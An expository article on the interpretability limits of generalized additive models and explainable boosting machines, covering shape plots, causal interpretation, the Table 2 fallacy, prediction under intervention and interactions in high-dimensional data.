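# The limits of intelligible additive models: causal claims, high-dimensional inputs and the need for understandable features

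## What an additive model is and what its plots show

A generalized additive model (GAM) predicts an outcome by adding up separate contributions, one from each input feature. A feature is one column of a data table, such as a patient's age or a borrower's income. In a linear model, each extra year of age changes the prediction by the same amount, whereas a GAM allows a feature's contribution to rise, fall and level off as the feature changes. Because the contributions are only added together, a person can read the whole model by graphing each one and studying the graphs one at a time.

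The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed GAMs in the 1980s. In the 2010s computer scientists began to build the curves from small decision trees, for use in medicine and other fields where people want to inspect a model before they rely on it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) calls GAMs "the gold standard for intelligibility", provided that each term involves very few features. Intelligibility here means how well people can see what the model does. A GAM does not by itself provide other things people often want: evidence that changing a feature would change the outcome, accuracy close to that of deep neural networks on images and speech, or a way to make sense of features they do not understand.

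### From terms to a probability

The general form of the model is

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

Here $y$ is the outcome and $E[y]$ is its expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of "yes". Each $x_j$ is the value of one feature, and the feature's *shape function* $f_j$ turns that value into a contribution. The intercept $\beta_0$ is a constant. The *link function* $g$ is a fixed conversion from the scale of the outcome to the scale on which the contributions add up.

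A house price needs no conversion, and every contribution is an amount of money. Probabilities need one because they cannot exceed 1. InterpretML's *What the FAQ*, part of the documentation of an open-source package from Microsoft, gives the example of two features that each contribute 0.6, which would add up to a meaningless probability of 1.2. An additive classifier therefore adds contributions on the scale of *log odds*, $\log(p/(1-p))$. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Their logarithm can take any value and equals zero at a probability of one half. The inverse of the link then turns the total $s$ back into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$.

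Take an invented model of the risk that a patient with an infection dies in hospital. It has three features: age, temperature and breathing rate. The intercept is −2.20, which on its own corresponds to a risk of about 10%. An invented patient is 78 years old, where the age curve stands at +0.60. Her temperature is 40.8 °C, where the temperature curve stands at +0.90, and her breathing rate is normal, which contributes −0.30. Then

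$$s = -2.20 + 0.60 + 0.90 - 0.30 = -1.00, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.00}} \approx 0.27$$

Her predicted risk is 27%. Without her fever's contribution, the total would be −1.90 and the risk 13%, so the fever adds 14 percentage points. For a much healthier patient, whose other terms and intercept sum to −4.90, the same +0.90 raises the predicted risk only from 0.7% to 1.8%. In both cases the fever term multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A reader who reads the vertical axis of such a graph as a probability will therefore misjudge how much a feature changes the risk.

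The formula alone does not determine the height of the curves. Adding 5 to the age curve and subtracting 5 from the temperature curve leaves every prediction unchanged. Caruana and colleagues remove this ambiguity by *centring* each curve, which means subtracting its average over the training data. Each curve then averages zero across the patients in that data, and the intercept carries the overall level. Zero on the graph marks the average contribution among those patients, not a healthy value or the absence of an effect. In a hospital with older patients, the same age curve would sit lower at every age because the subtracted average would be higher.

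Centring also lets an expert delete a term without shifting the average total. Caruana and colleagues write that if every term were deleted, the model would predict the observed base rate for everybody. This is only roughly right when the totals are log-odds, because converting the average log-odds to a probability doesn't generally give the average probability. For example, two patients with totals of −1.2 and −3.2 have an average total of −2.2, which corresponds to 10%, but the average of their probabilities is 13.5%.

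### Curves built from small trees

An *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) is a GAM whose shape functions come from many small decision trees. The smallest possible tree contains one yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient is 67 or older, and outputs one number for "yes" and another for "no".

InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* describes training by boosting, in which each new tree corrects some of the error that the earlier trees left. Every curve starts flat. The algorithm takes the first feature, say age, finds the small tree on age alone that best reduces the current errors, and adds a small fraction of that tree's output to the age curve. It then does the same for temperature, using the errors that remain. After going through all the features, it returns to age and begins another round, and there may be thousands of rounds. Because each step is so small, the order of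 the features hardly matters, and when two features carry much the same information, the algorithm does not assign their whole effect to whichever comes first.

Each tree in this procedure uses only one feature, so all the age trees add up to a single function of age. That function is flat between the thresholds and jumps at each one. The software can therefore replace the trees with a list of value ranges and a score for each range. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) describe how the program then makes a prediction by looking up one score per feature, adding the scores, and converting the total.

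Strict rotation is no longer the default. According to InterpretML's reference page for *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the version that predicts quantities, the software has since February 2024 mixed in "greedy" steps, which do not wait for a feature's turn, and smoothed the curves early in training. The developers add that these changes can improve accuracy but may also alter the graphs. Two people who train an EBM on the same data with different releases can therefore get different graphs.

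EBMs also use *bagging*, which means the software trains several complete models, each on a random part of the data (85%, according to the FAQ), and averages them. The spread between these models gives the error bars on the graphs. InterpretML's developers call the error bars rough estimates and advise more scepticism about a curve where the bars are wide.

What trees on single features cannot capture is an *interaction*, an effect of two or more features together that no sum of single-feature functions can reproduce. Suppose a drug lowers the risk for patients with healthy kidneys and raises it for patients with failing ones. A GAM has one contribution for the drug, the same for everybody, and cannot represent both facts. A *GA2M* is a GAM with some two-feature terms added:

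$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

where the last sum runs over a selected set of pairs. Each pair term is a two-way table of scores, which a reader can view as a heat map, with colour in place of height. Caruana and colleagues build the model in stages. They train the best GAM they can, then rank all possible pairs by what each could explain of the error that remains, and keep the top $k$. They choose $k$ by cross-validation, that is, by testing different values on data held out from training. Selection matters because pairs multiply quickly: 46 features make 1,035 pairs, of which their pneumonia model kept 10.

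### What a shape plot is

A *shape plot* is the graph of a shape function, with the feature on the horizontal axis and its contribution on the vertical axis. In a GAM, it is a complete and exact account of how the model uses that feature, because the feature enters the prediction nowhere else and the height of the curve is the number the model adds. InterpretML's *EBM Internals* demonstrates this exactness by printing the stored scores of a small model, which are identical to the values on its graphs.

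Few other kinds of explanation have this property. A shape plot shows part of the additive model itself, whereas people usually explain a deep network by fitting a simpler model to its behaviour and showing that instead. It is then unclear how closely the simpler model agrees with the network.

In practice this exactness has limits. If a GA2M has a pair term that contains age, the age curve shows only part of age's effect, and the reader needs the heat map as well. Missing values are a less obvious problem, because the software gives them their own score but its graphs do not show it. In the binary-classification part of InterpretML's *EBM Internals*, a toy model of four rows gives a missing value of its first feature a score of +13.0 in log odds, larger than any score visible on that feature's plot. The developers suggest looking up the score by hand or recoding missing values as an extreme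 number that the graph will display. Terms of three or more features are also possible, but according to the release notes reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*, a model with such terms no longer has exact overall graphs, though the breakdown of a single prediction stays exact.

### The model and the world

All of this describes the model. How well a curve also describes the world is a separate question, which the small regression model in *EBM Internals* illustrates. Its training data have three rows, each with a country, a number and an outcome: Peru, 7, 450; Fiji, 8, 550; Peru, 9, 350. The intercept is 450. The table compares the trained EBM's scores with those of a second, made-up additive model.

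| Value | Score in the trained EBM | Score in the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Fiji | +84.55 | +100 |
| Peru | −42.28 | −50 |
| 7 | +42.28 | +50 |
| 8 | +15.45 | 0 |
| 9 | −57.72 | −50 |

Both models have centred curves and reproduce all three outcomes. For a new row, Peru with the number 8, the EBM predicts 423 and the other model predicts 400. Each set of plots describes its own model exactly, but the two models cannot both be right about Peru. Three rows are an extreme case, but a reader could not tell from either set of plots that the other model exists.

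The difference between model and world is clearest in "what if" questions. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, propose to call a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change to a feature will change the model's output. GAMs are very intelligible by this standard. For the invented patient with the fever, anyone can read the height of the temperature curve at 37 °C, add up the terms again, and get the prediction for an otherwise identical patient. But the curve may be unrelated to what would happen to her if a nurse gave her a drug that brought her temperature down to 37 °C.

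That second question is about a *causal effect*, which is the change in an outcome that would follow from setting a feature to another value by intervention. A *confounder* influences both the feature and the outcome, creating an association between them that is not an effect of the feature. For example, a more severe infection raises both the patient's temperature and the risk of death, but a drug that only lowers the temperature does not treat the infection. A *mediator* is a variable through which the feature acts on the outcome. Age, for example, may raise the risk partly by weakening the kidneys. If the model also includes a measurement of kidney function, the kidney curve can absorb that part of the effect, and the age curve then understates the total effect of age.

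Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting their pneumonia curves causally. The curves are based on correlation and could change after retraining with other features added or removed.

### Too many features, and features without meaning

Weld and Bansal are enthusiastic about GA2Ms, which makes their list of limitations more useful. They write that the models are competitively accurate when the data have a moderate number of features that are meaningful to people. But they say intelligible models perform far worse than deep networks on data with millions of features, such as text, audio, images and video. They give no measurements for this comparison, which describes the field in 2018.

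Weld and Bansal also point out that the number of graphs to inspect could grow with the square of the number of features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, contains 150,528 numbers. A GAM with one feature per number would have 150,528 shape plots, and a GA2M would have about 11 billion pairs to choose from. Their description of GA2Ms as restricted to outcomes with two classes is now out of date. The multiclass part of InterpretML's *EBM Internals* covers EBMs with three classes, which have one score per class for every value range. Weld and Bansal also doubted that people could still read such a model, and the existence of software for building one doesn't show that they can.

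InterpretML's developers describe a similar limit. In December 2025, their FAQ still gave the answer "Not yet" to the question of whether the package supports explanations for image and text data. The FAQ is partly out of date, since it also says that users cannot force a curve to rise or fall steadily during training, an option the developers added in March 2024. But neither the release notes up to July 2025 nor those of March 2026, in *github interpretml/interpret v0.7.7* (2026), mention support for images or text, and the documentation menu had no entry for it in April 2026. A separate extension, Interpret-Text, does explain some text models, including linear models that work from the individual words in a document, according to the web notes *interpret text*.

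The remaining limitation is that users must understand the features, in small tables as well as large ones. Weld and Bansal write that users who are confused about what the terms mean will not understand the model or be able to ask meaningful "what if" questions about it. A curve for "BUN" is exact, for example, but readers can judge whether it is plausible only if they know that BUN stands for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measurement that can point to kidney damage. Caruana and colleagues say that in actual use they would put a link beside each graph to a page that explains what the feature is, how clinicians measure it, and which values are normal.

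Weld and Bansal observe that single pixels are too low-level to mean anything to users, so explanations of image classifiers need other terms, such as regions or named parts of the picture. Even if an additive model of raw pixels were as accurate as a deep network, each plot would show exactly how one pixel's brightness affects the prediction, but a reader couldn't tell whether the curve made sense.

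## Mathematical results: when a curve equals a causal effect

When the outcome is a plain quantity that needs no conversion (an *identity link*), training a GAM means looking for the curves that make the average squared error as small as possible. At the minimum, each curve satisfies

$$f_j(x) = E\Big[\,Y - \beta_0 - \sum_{k \neq j} f_k(X_k)\ \Big|\ X_j = x\Big]$$

The vertical bar means "among the cases where". The height of the curve at $x$ is the average, among cases where the feature equals $x$, of the outcome minus the contributions of the other curves. An EBM only comes close to this minimum, because the software smooths the curves and averages several models. The result is roughly the best additive fit to the association in the data, given the other features.

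A causal effect is a different average. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes it as $E[Y \mid do(X_j = x)]$, the expected outcome if somebody set the feature to $x$ for the whole population. In the earlier fever example, suppose everybody has a baseline risk of death of 5%, a severe infection adds 20 percentage points, and temperature adds nothing. Suppose also that 10% of patients with a normal temperature have a severe infection, compared with 60% of patients with a fever. Then 7% of patients with a normal temperature die, and 17% of patients with a fever. If a GAM adds up these risks directly and has temperature as its only feature, its curve rises by 10 points, although the causal effect is zero. With severity as a second feature, the formula subtracts the 20 points for severe infection before averaging, and the temperature curve is flat.

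Here, adding a feature made the curve match the causal effect. But the wrong feature can move the curve away from it, so choosing which features to add requires a rule.

### The back-door condition

Pearl's rule starts from a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A *back-door path* from a feature to the outcome is a chain of arrows, in whatever direction they point, that begins with an arrow into the feature. In the fever example the path is temperature ← severity → death. A set of other variables satisfies the back-door condition if

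1. none of them is a consequence of the feature, and
2. together they block every back-door path.

Holding a common cause fixed blocks the path through it, and so does holding fixed an intermediate step in a chain. A *collider*, a variable with two arrows of the path pointing into it, blocks the path when left alone and opens it when held fixed. For example, if a hospital admits people for either a broken leg or pneumonia, patients without a broken leg are more likely to have pneumonia, although the two conditions have nothing to do with each other.

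If a set of variables $X_C$ satisfies the condition, the causal effect follows from observational data:

$$E[Y \mid do(X_j = x)] = \int E[Y \mid X_j = x, X_C = c]\, dP(c)$$

The average on the right is over the values of $X_C$ in the whole population, not only among people with the value $x$. If half the patients in the fever example have a fever, 35% of all patients have a severe infection. The formula then gives a risk of 12% at either temperature, which is correct.

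Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, start from the "curious coincidence" that the right-hand side is also the definition of the *partial dependence plot*. Jerome Friedman proposed this plot in 2001 to inspect models that nobody can read directly. To draw one, a program sets the feature to $x$ in every row of the data, leaves the other features as they are, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values of $x$. The plot therefore estimates the causal effect if the model is close to the true $E[Y \mid X]$ and the other features satisfy the back-door condition.

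Zhao and Hastie wrote about random forests and similar models, but their result carries over to GAMs. With an identity link, the partial dependence of an additive model is

$$PD_j(x) = E\Big[\beta_0 + f_j(x) + \sum_{k \neq j} f_k(X_k)\Big] = f_j(x) + \beta_0 + \sum_{k \neq j} E[f_k(X_k)]$$

Only $f_j(x)$ depends on $x$. If the curves are centred, every term of the last sum is zero, and the partial dependence plot is the shape plot shifted vertically by the intercept. Any conditions that justify a causal reading of one plot therefore justify it for the other.

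Zhao and Hastie ask for a model that predicts well, knowledge of the causal structure, and a tool for drawing the curve. A GAM provides the curve directly and often predicts well, but the causal knowledge has to come from elsewhere. In their main example, house prices in 506 areas around Boston, they assume that air pollution causes none of the other features and that those features block every back-door path. The plots then suggest that prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until a fairly high concentration, where they drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from remaining confounding, and they say that their causal assumptions rest on their own subjective judgment. Adjustment matters a great deal in these data, where controlling for the other features reverses the trend in prices with distance from the centre. In their view, such plots can only suggest hypotheses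 and should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

### Log odds change the size of a curve

The derivation above does not hold when the shape function is in log odds, as it is for a classifier, because the causal formula averages probabilities. If $R$ is the sum of a patient's other terms and $\sigma$ converts log odds to a probability, the partial dependence is $E[\sigma(\beta_0 + f_j(x) + R)]$. Since $\sigma$ is increasing, this average is higher wherever $f_j(x)$ is higher. The two plots therefore show effects in the same direction, but the sizes may differ.

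Suppose a coin toss decides who is exposed to a hazard, so confounding is impossible, and suppose the population consists of two groups of equal size.

| | Risk without the hazard | Risk with the hazard | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 50% | 9 |
| Group B | 50% | 90% | 9 |
| Everybody | 30% | 70% | 5.4 |

The odds ratio is the odds with the hazard divided by the odds without it. A GAM with features for both hazard and group shows a step of 2.20 for the hazard, the logarithm of an odds ratio of 9. Retraining without the group feature shrinks the step to 1.69. The hazard still adds 40 percentage points of risk in each group and in the whole population. Neither model is wrong, because odds ratios do not average the way risk differences do, a property statisticians call *non-collapsibility*.

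The two features are independent here, so the change is not due to correlation between features, the reason Caruana and colleagues give for such changes. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, avoid this complication by assuming that the outcome is rare at every level of the other variables. Pooling then barely changes the odds ratio. With baseline risks of 0.1% and 0.5% and an odds ratio of 9 in each group, the pooled ratio is 8.9. Hospital mortality of 10% or 20% is too high for this assumption to hold.

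When two features are independent, as here, non-collapsibility can pull a step towards zero but cannot reverse it. A reversal needs another explanation, such as confounding. According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the coefficient that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. These factors raise the risk of flu and presumably also make vaccination more likely.

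### What a causal reading requires

Unrecorded confounders are the most familiar obstacle. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from PREDICT, a cardiovascular risk model developed on primary-care data from more than 400,000 New Zealanders. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes medication to lower it, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%. This does not show that stopping the medication would lower her risk. Earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model does not include, probably led doctors to prescribe the medication and also raised the risk.

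Recording more variables does not always help, because including mediators or colliders in the model can bias the estimate. van Geloven and colleagues discuss an analysis of more than 17 million British adults in which current smokers had a lower hazard of dying from Covid-19 than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking causes, so their coefficients absorbed part of smoking's harm. This could explain a weaker association, but a second mechanism could make it negative. If some genetic factor raises both the risk of respiratory disease and the risk of death, respiratory disease is a collider. Among people with respiratory disease, non-smokers are then more likely to carry the genetic risk, which makes non-smokers look worse. The analysts had warned against a causal reading, but policy-makers at first read the result causally, which almost led France to exclude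 smokers from its shielding policies.

A collider that isn't an input to the model can still bias it by affecting who is in the data. Van Geloven and colleagues imagine an infection model trained on users of a Covid-19 app. If inactive people and people with symptoms are both more likely to use the app, exercise will appear to raise the risk of infection among its users.

The back-door formula also requires *overlap*, because it uses the expected outcome for every value of the feature combined with every set of other features that occurs in the population. If doctors give every patient over 90 the same treatment, there are no data on what the alternative would do at that age. A GAM will still produce a prediction, because it can add the values of any two curves even if nobody in the data had that combination. That is why the two models in the three-row example gave different predictions for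 Peru with the number 8.

Finally, the additive form has to be right. Suppose again that a drug helps patients with healthy kidneys and harms those with failing ones, changing the risk by 10 points either way, and that the two groups are equally large. The drug's average effect is zero. Doctors give it to half of the patients with healthy kidneys and to a tenth of the others, choosing at random within each group. Even with kidney health in the model, the best additive fit by least squares shows the drug lowering the risk by 4.7 points. This is because least squares gives more weight to the group with healthy kidneys, where treated and untreated patients are more evenly mixed. A GA2M can represent both effects if the software selects the interaction between the drug and kidney health.

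Randomisation meets most of these conditions. If a coin toss sets a feature's value and the other features all predate the toss, there is no back-door path and none of the other features can be a consequence of that value. Van Geloven and colleagues say that purely predictive methods can yield predictions about treatment choices only with data from randomised trials, though they add that trials are often small and have strict entry criteria. With any other data, someone has to argue for the causal diagram, even when using a causal effect estimator that has EBMs as a component.

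### One model cannot suit every feature

Even with a perfect causal diagram, the plots of one model would not all be causal in the same sense. Medical papers often describe their participants in Table 1 and list the adjusted associations of every variable in one regression in Table 2. Westreich and Greenland named the habit of interpreting all these numbers in the same way the *Table 2 fallacy*.

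Their example is a model of ten-year stroke risk with three variables: HIV infection, smoking and age. In their diagram, age affects smoking, smoking and age affect the chance of HIV infection, and all three affect stroke. Even when all three coefficients are correct, they measure different kinds of effect. The coefficient of HIV is its total effect, since adjusting for smoking and age blocks the back-door paths. The coefficient of smoking leaves out the effect smoking has through HIV, because the model holds HIV fixed. The coefficient of age leaves out any effect age has through smoking or HIV.

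Westreich and Greenland then add an unrecorded variable that affects only smoking and stroke. The coefficient of HIV remains valid, but the coefficient of smoking is now confounded. The coefficient of age is also biased, even though the new variable is unrelated to age, because smoking is now a collider between the two and the model has to include smoking to estimate the effect of HIV correctly.

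The same argument applies to a page of shape plots, where every curve is drawn in the same way. Each plot adjusts for all the other features in the model. By the first half of the back-door condition, all the plots can meet the criterion for a total effect only if no feature in the model causes another. Medical data rarely satisfy this. The features in Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model include diabetes, renal failure and blood urea nitrogen, and failing kidneys raise the level of urea in the blood. *Causal Dependence Plots (2023)* proves a related result, that partial dependence plots show *natural direct effects* on a model's output, meaning the change in the prediction when one feature changes and all others keep their values. A feature's curve therefore omits any effect it has through the other features. Tennant (2020) subtitled the talk *Table 2 Fallacy* "why interpretation needs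 more than transparency", a point that applies well to GAMs.

Westreich and Greenland's remedy is to fit a separate model for each total effect. In their example, the model for HIV contains all three variables, the model for smoking omits HIV, and the model for age contains age alone. They concede that other researchers sometimes need direct effects, which the text should then label as such. The remedy is a greater sacrifice for GAM users than for epidemiologists, because GAM users give up the single set of plots. Reporting several adjusted effects from one model "remains common in published literature", according to *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy*, a later analysis of almost three million births in California.

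### Asthma and intensive care

Even a causal curve can mislead the person who uses it. In an invented example, a hospital treats pneumonia patients, some of whom have asthma. The doctors worry about the asthmatics, so they send 90% of them to intensive care but only 10% of the other patients.

| | Asthma | No asthma | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths with intensive care | 6% | 4% | +0.43 |
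| Deaths without intensive care | 20% | 12% | +0.61 |
| Share who receive intensive care | 90% | 10% | |
| Deaths in the hospital's records | 7.4% | 11.2% | −0.46 |

The last row follows from the others. For asthmatics, 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 20% = 7.4%; for other patients, 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 12% = 11.2%. A GAM that includes asthma but not the type of care will therefore have a step of about −0.46 in its asthma plot, even though asthmatics do worse than other patients both with and without intensive care.

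In this example, intensive care is a mediator rather than a confounder, because asthma leads to intensive care and intensive care leads to survival. If nothing else connects asthma with death, the model satisfies the back-door condition, and −0.46 is the total effect of asthma on the log odds of death under the hospital's old habits. Asthma lowered the number of deaths there because it got people into intensive care. Caruana and colleagues, who report a similar pattern in real pneumonia data, write that models "incorrectly learn that asthma lowers risk". For the invented hospital, that statement is wrong about the total effect under the old habits, though it is right about the effect asthma would have without the extra care.

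Someone doing triage has to decide which patients can do without intensive care, so they need to know what happens to patients who don't get it. For that question, the asthma step is +0.61. If the hospital used the GAM's ranking to withhold intensive care from asthmatics, 200 of every 1,000 would die instead of 74. Deleting the asthma term would also give the wrong answer, because it sets the step to zero.

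Adding care as a feature would help in this example. The asthma step would then lie between +0.43 and +0.61, because an additive model has to compromise when the two values differ. But this assumes that, among both asthmatics and non-asthmatics, doctors choose patients for intensive care without regard to how ill they are. In practice, doctors send the sickest patients, so the care curve could show intensive care raising the risk of death, as blood pressure medication appeared to raise cardiovascular risk in PREDICT.

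### Prediction under intervention

Triage requires a *prediction under intervention*, which is the risk for a particular patient if doctors choose a particular treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, September 2025) contrast this with risk "under current care", which a model predicts if its developers ignore treatment. A low risk under current care may mean that the patient is healthy or that similar patients have received good treatment. They give the example of QRISK3, a British model that doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Its developers ignored statins that people began taking during follow-up, so a person may appear at low risk because similar people later started treatment.

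Training only on patients who received the same treatment does not help either. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 prognostic studies on a heart-lung machine therapy. All 58 used only patients who had received the therapy, yet 11 stated that their main aim was to support the decision whether to start it.

Pure prediction can still be useful for decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems (2025)* argues that this depends on whether an institution knows enough about the costs and benefits of the alternatives. If a hospital knows from trials that a treatment helps high-risk patients most, it may need only a good ranking of patients by risk. But an accurate ranking does not establish that the treatment helps those patients most. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories (2026)*, a review of models of disease over time, describes the same limitation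 in newer systems, which can be excellent at prognosis under the care patients actually received and still fail to predict what a different treatment would do.

A model may even become more accurate while its use shortens patients' lives. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023, published in *Patterns* in 2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues imagine a medical centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The centre reserves the therapy for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model uses tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiation.

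In an invented example, half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. When everybody receives radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast tumours survive for six months. Without radiotherapy, only 20% of patients with fast tumours survive that long. After the centre adopts the model and stops giving these patients radiotherapy, overall survival falls from 50% to 40%. Accuracy for such a model is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened. A GAM with growth rate as its only feature would rank patients the same way, and its shape plot, though exact and readable, would not reveal the problem.

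Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this happens under fairly ordinary conditions. If the old policy was to treat everybody, the new one treats only patients with a good predicted outcome, and the treatment benefits all groups, then the AUC stays the same or rises while the patients who lose the treatment do worse. The proof does not depend on how accurate the model was beforehand. In their simulations, some harmful deployments raised the AUC by more than 0.1. A model can also lead to better treatment for high-risk patients and have its AUC fall because those patients stop dying. The failure is easier to see in the asthma example. If the invented hospital reserved intensive care for the patients whom the model ranked as high-risk, 20% of asthmatics would die, compared with 4% of the others, which is the reverse of the model's ranking.

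Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual frequencies, does not show whether deploying a model helped or harmed patients. In the radiotherapy example it would at least reveal a problem, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. But a deployment that saved lives would also make the model miscalibrated. In the setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues study, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Their proofs cover a single yes-or-no feature and an old policy that treated everybody or nobody, so they do not show how common the problem is in practice. They prefer a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares how patients fare.

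A model that includes treatment can count its benefit twice when patients return for later visits. If a drug has lowered a patient's blood pressure, the lower reading already reduces the predicted risk at the next visit, and the model may then subtract the drug's benefit again. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention (2026)* describes a method that holds mediators such as blood pressure at the level they would have had without treatment. On the records of 4 million British patients, a simpler model that adjusted the risk for treatment gave inconsistent estimates over time. The new method removed the inconsistency and ranked patients at least as well. The paper also proposes a two-component version, with a predictive model of baseline risk and a separate model of the intervention's effect. A GAM could serve as the baseline model, but its shape plots could not show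 the intervention's effect.

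## Mathematical results: what additivity gains and loses with many inputs

People use the phrase *curse of dimensionality* for two problems that grow with the number of inputs. The first is how many cases a program needs to learn a function of many features. The second is how many terms or network weights it takes to write the function down, even for somebody who already knows it. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction in *Position*, a paper on the theory of deep learning. Additive models largely avoid the first problem, but only by assuming that interactions are absent. When that assumption is badly wrong, as it is for pixels and sound, there can be too many missing terms to add back.

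### How much data a function needs

Suppose a program predicts a patient's risk by looking up past patients who resemble her. Splitting each of the 46 features in Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model into "low" and "high" gives $2^{46}$ combinations, about 70 trillion, so nearly every combination would have no past patients. An additive model doesn't need patients who are similar in every respect. To estimate the age curve at 78, it can use everyone of about that age and subtract the contributions of their other features.

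Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, worked out how fast any method can learn a function if all it can assume is that the function is smooth. Let $n$ be the number of cases, $d$ the number of features, and $s$ the number of times one can differentiate the function. The average squared error then falls at best in proportion to

$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$$

Three years later, in *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models* (1985), Stone proved that for additive functions the $d$ in this formula becomes 1:

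$$n^{-2s/(2s+1)}$$

A model with a few two-feature terms, such as a GA2M, should fall in between. A summary of the 1985 paper in a mathematics database, *Additive regression and other nonparametric models* (1985), describes a rule of thumb from it, by which the rate depends on the largest number of features in any one term. For 46 features and $s = 2$, the formulas give:

| What the method assumes | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
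|---|---|---|
| A smooth function of all 46 features | 5,800 times as much | 3 trillion times as much |
| A sum of functions of two features (rule of thumb) | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| A sum of functions of one feature | 2.4 times | 18 times |

The fast rate holds for the distance to the closest additive function, which need not be the truth. If $f$ is the true function, $f^*$ its closest additive approximation and $\hat f$ the additive model that the program has learned, the error splits into two parts:

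$$E\big[(f - \hat f)^2\big] = E\big[(f - f^*)^2\big] + E\big[(f^* - \hat f)^2\big]$$

More data quickly shrink the last term but not the one before it, which is the part of the truth that no additive function can express. With a few thousand patients, an additive model can still be a good choice, because a small permanent error may do less harm than a general method's large and slowly shrinking one. It becomes a worse choice as the data grow.

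Stone's result is for models without a link function. Horowitz and Mammen (2004), in *Nonparametric Estimation of an Additive Model with a Link Function*, extended it to models with a known link. Their estimator learns twice-differentiable curves at the one-feature rate for any finite number of features. In *Rate-Optimal Estimation for a General Class of Nonparametric Regression Models* (2007), they covered unknown links as a special case of a model that also generalises neural networks. EBMs build their curves from trees rather than by these methods, so the theorems apply to them only by analogy.

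Rates also leave out constants. Each curve adds its own estimation error, so 46 curves add roughly 46 times as much as one. Stone's theorem assumes that the number of features stays fixed while the data grow without limit. A GAM of 150,528 pixel values, trained on 50,000 photographs, would have to learn about three curves per photograph, and the theorem's rate guarantees very little in that case.

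### Interactions that no curve can show

The simplest function that a GAM cannot fit is *exclusive-or*, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. For example, suppose a hallway lamp has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. If all four combinations of switch positions are equally common, the lamp is on half the time whether a given switch is up or down. The best additive fit is therefore a constant, with two flat shape plots, even though the two switches together completely determine whether the lamp is on.

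A cleverer choice of curves doesn't help. Write $S(a, b)$ for the total that an additive model assigns to switch positions $a$ and $b$, with 1 for up and 0 for down. Then

$$S(0,0) + S(1,1) = S(0,1) + S(1,0)$$

because each side contains the contribution of every switch position exactly once. A model that always classified the lamp correctly would need both totals on the right to lie above some threshold and both on the left below it, which is impossible. An increasing link function preserves the order of the totals, so it cannot rescue the model either. A GA2M needs only one pair term, a table with four entries.

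Other interactions disappear with the right link. *Why and When Can Deep* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2016) gives the product $xy$ as an example of a function that sums of single-feature curves cannot approximate. But for positive numbers $xy = e^{\log x + \log y}$, so a GAM with a logarithmic link represents it exactly. Another example is an alarm that sounds only when ten switches, each set by a coin toss, are all up. On the probability scale, the best additive fit explains about 1% of the variance. On the log-odds scale, an intercept of −190 and a contribution of +20 for each raised switch give a total of +10 when all ten are up and at most −10 otherwise, so the predicted probabilities are almost perfect.

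### Counting the missing terms

The *functional ANOVA* expansion (the name comes from "analysis of variance") splits any function into a constant, single-feature terms, pair terms, and so on up to one term that contains every feature:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots + f_{1 \dots d}(x_1, \dots, x_d)$$

Each term contains only what the terms with fewer features leave out. If the features are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of $f$, so we can calculate the share of that variance that comes from single-feature terms. A GAM keeps the constant and the single-feature terms, and a GA2M also keeps some of the pairwise terms. The full expansion has $2^d$ terms.

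For the hallway lamp, all the variance is in the pair term. If the lamp is instead wired to $N$ switches so that flipping any one of them changes it, its state depends only on the *parity* of the switches, that is, whether an odd number of them are up. Knowing the positions of all but one switch doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on. Every term is therefore zero except the constant and the term with all $N$ switches. For 20 switches, a table for that term has 1,048,576 entries, and a GA2M with all 190 pairs would predict the lamp's state no better than a coin toss.

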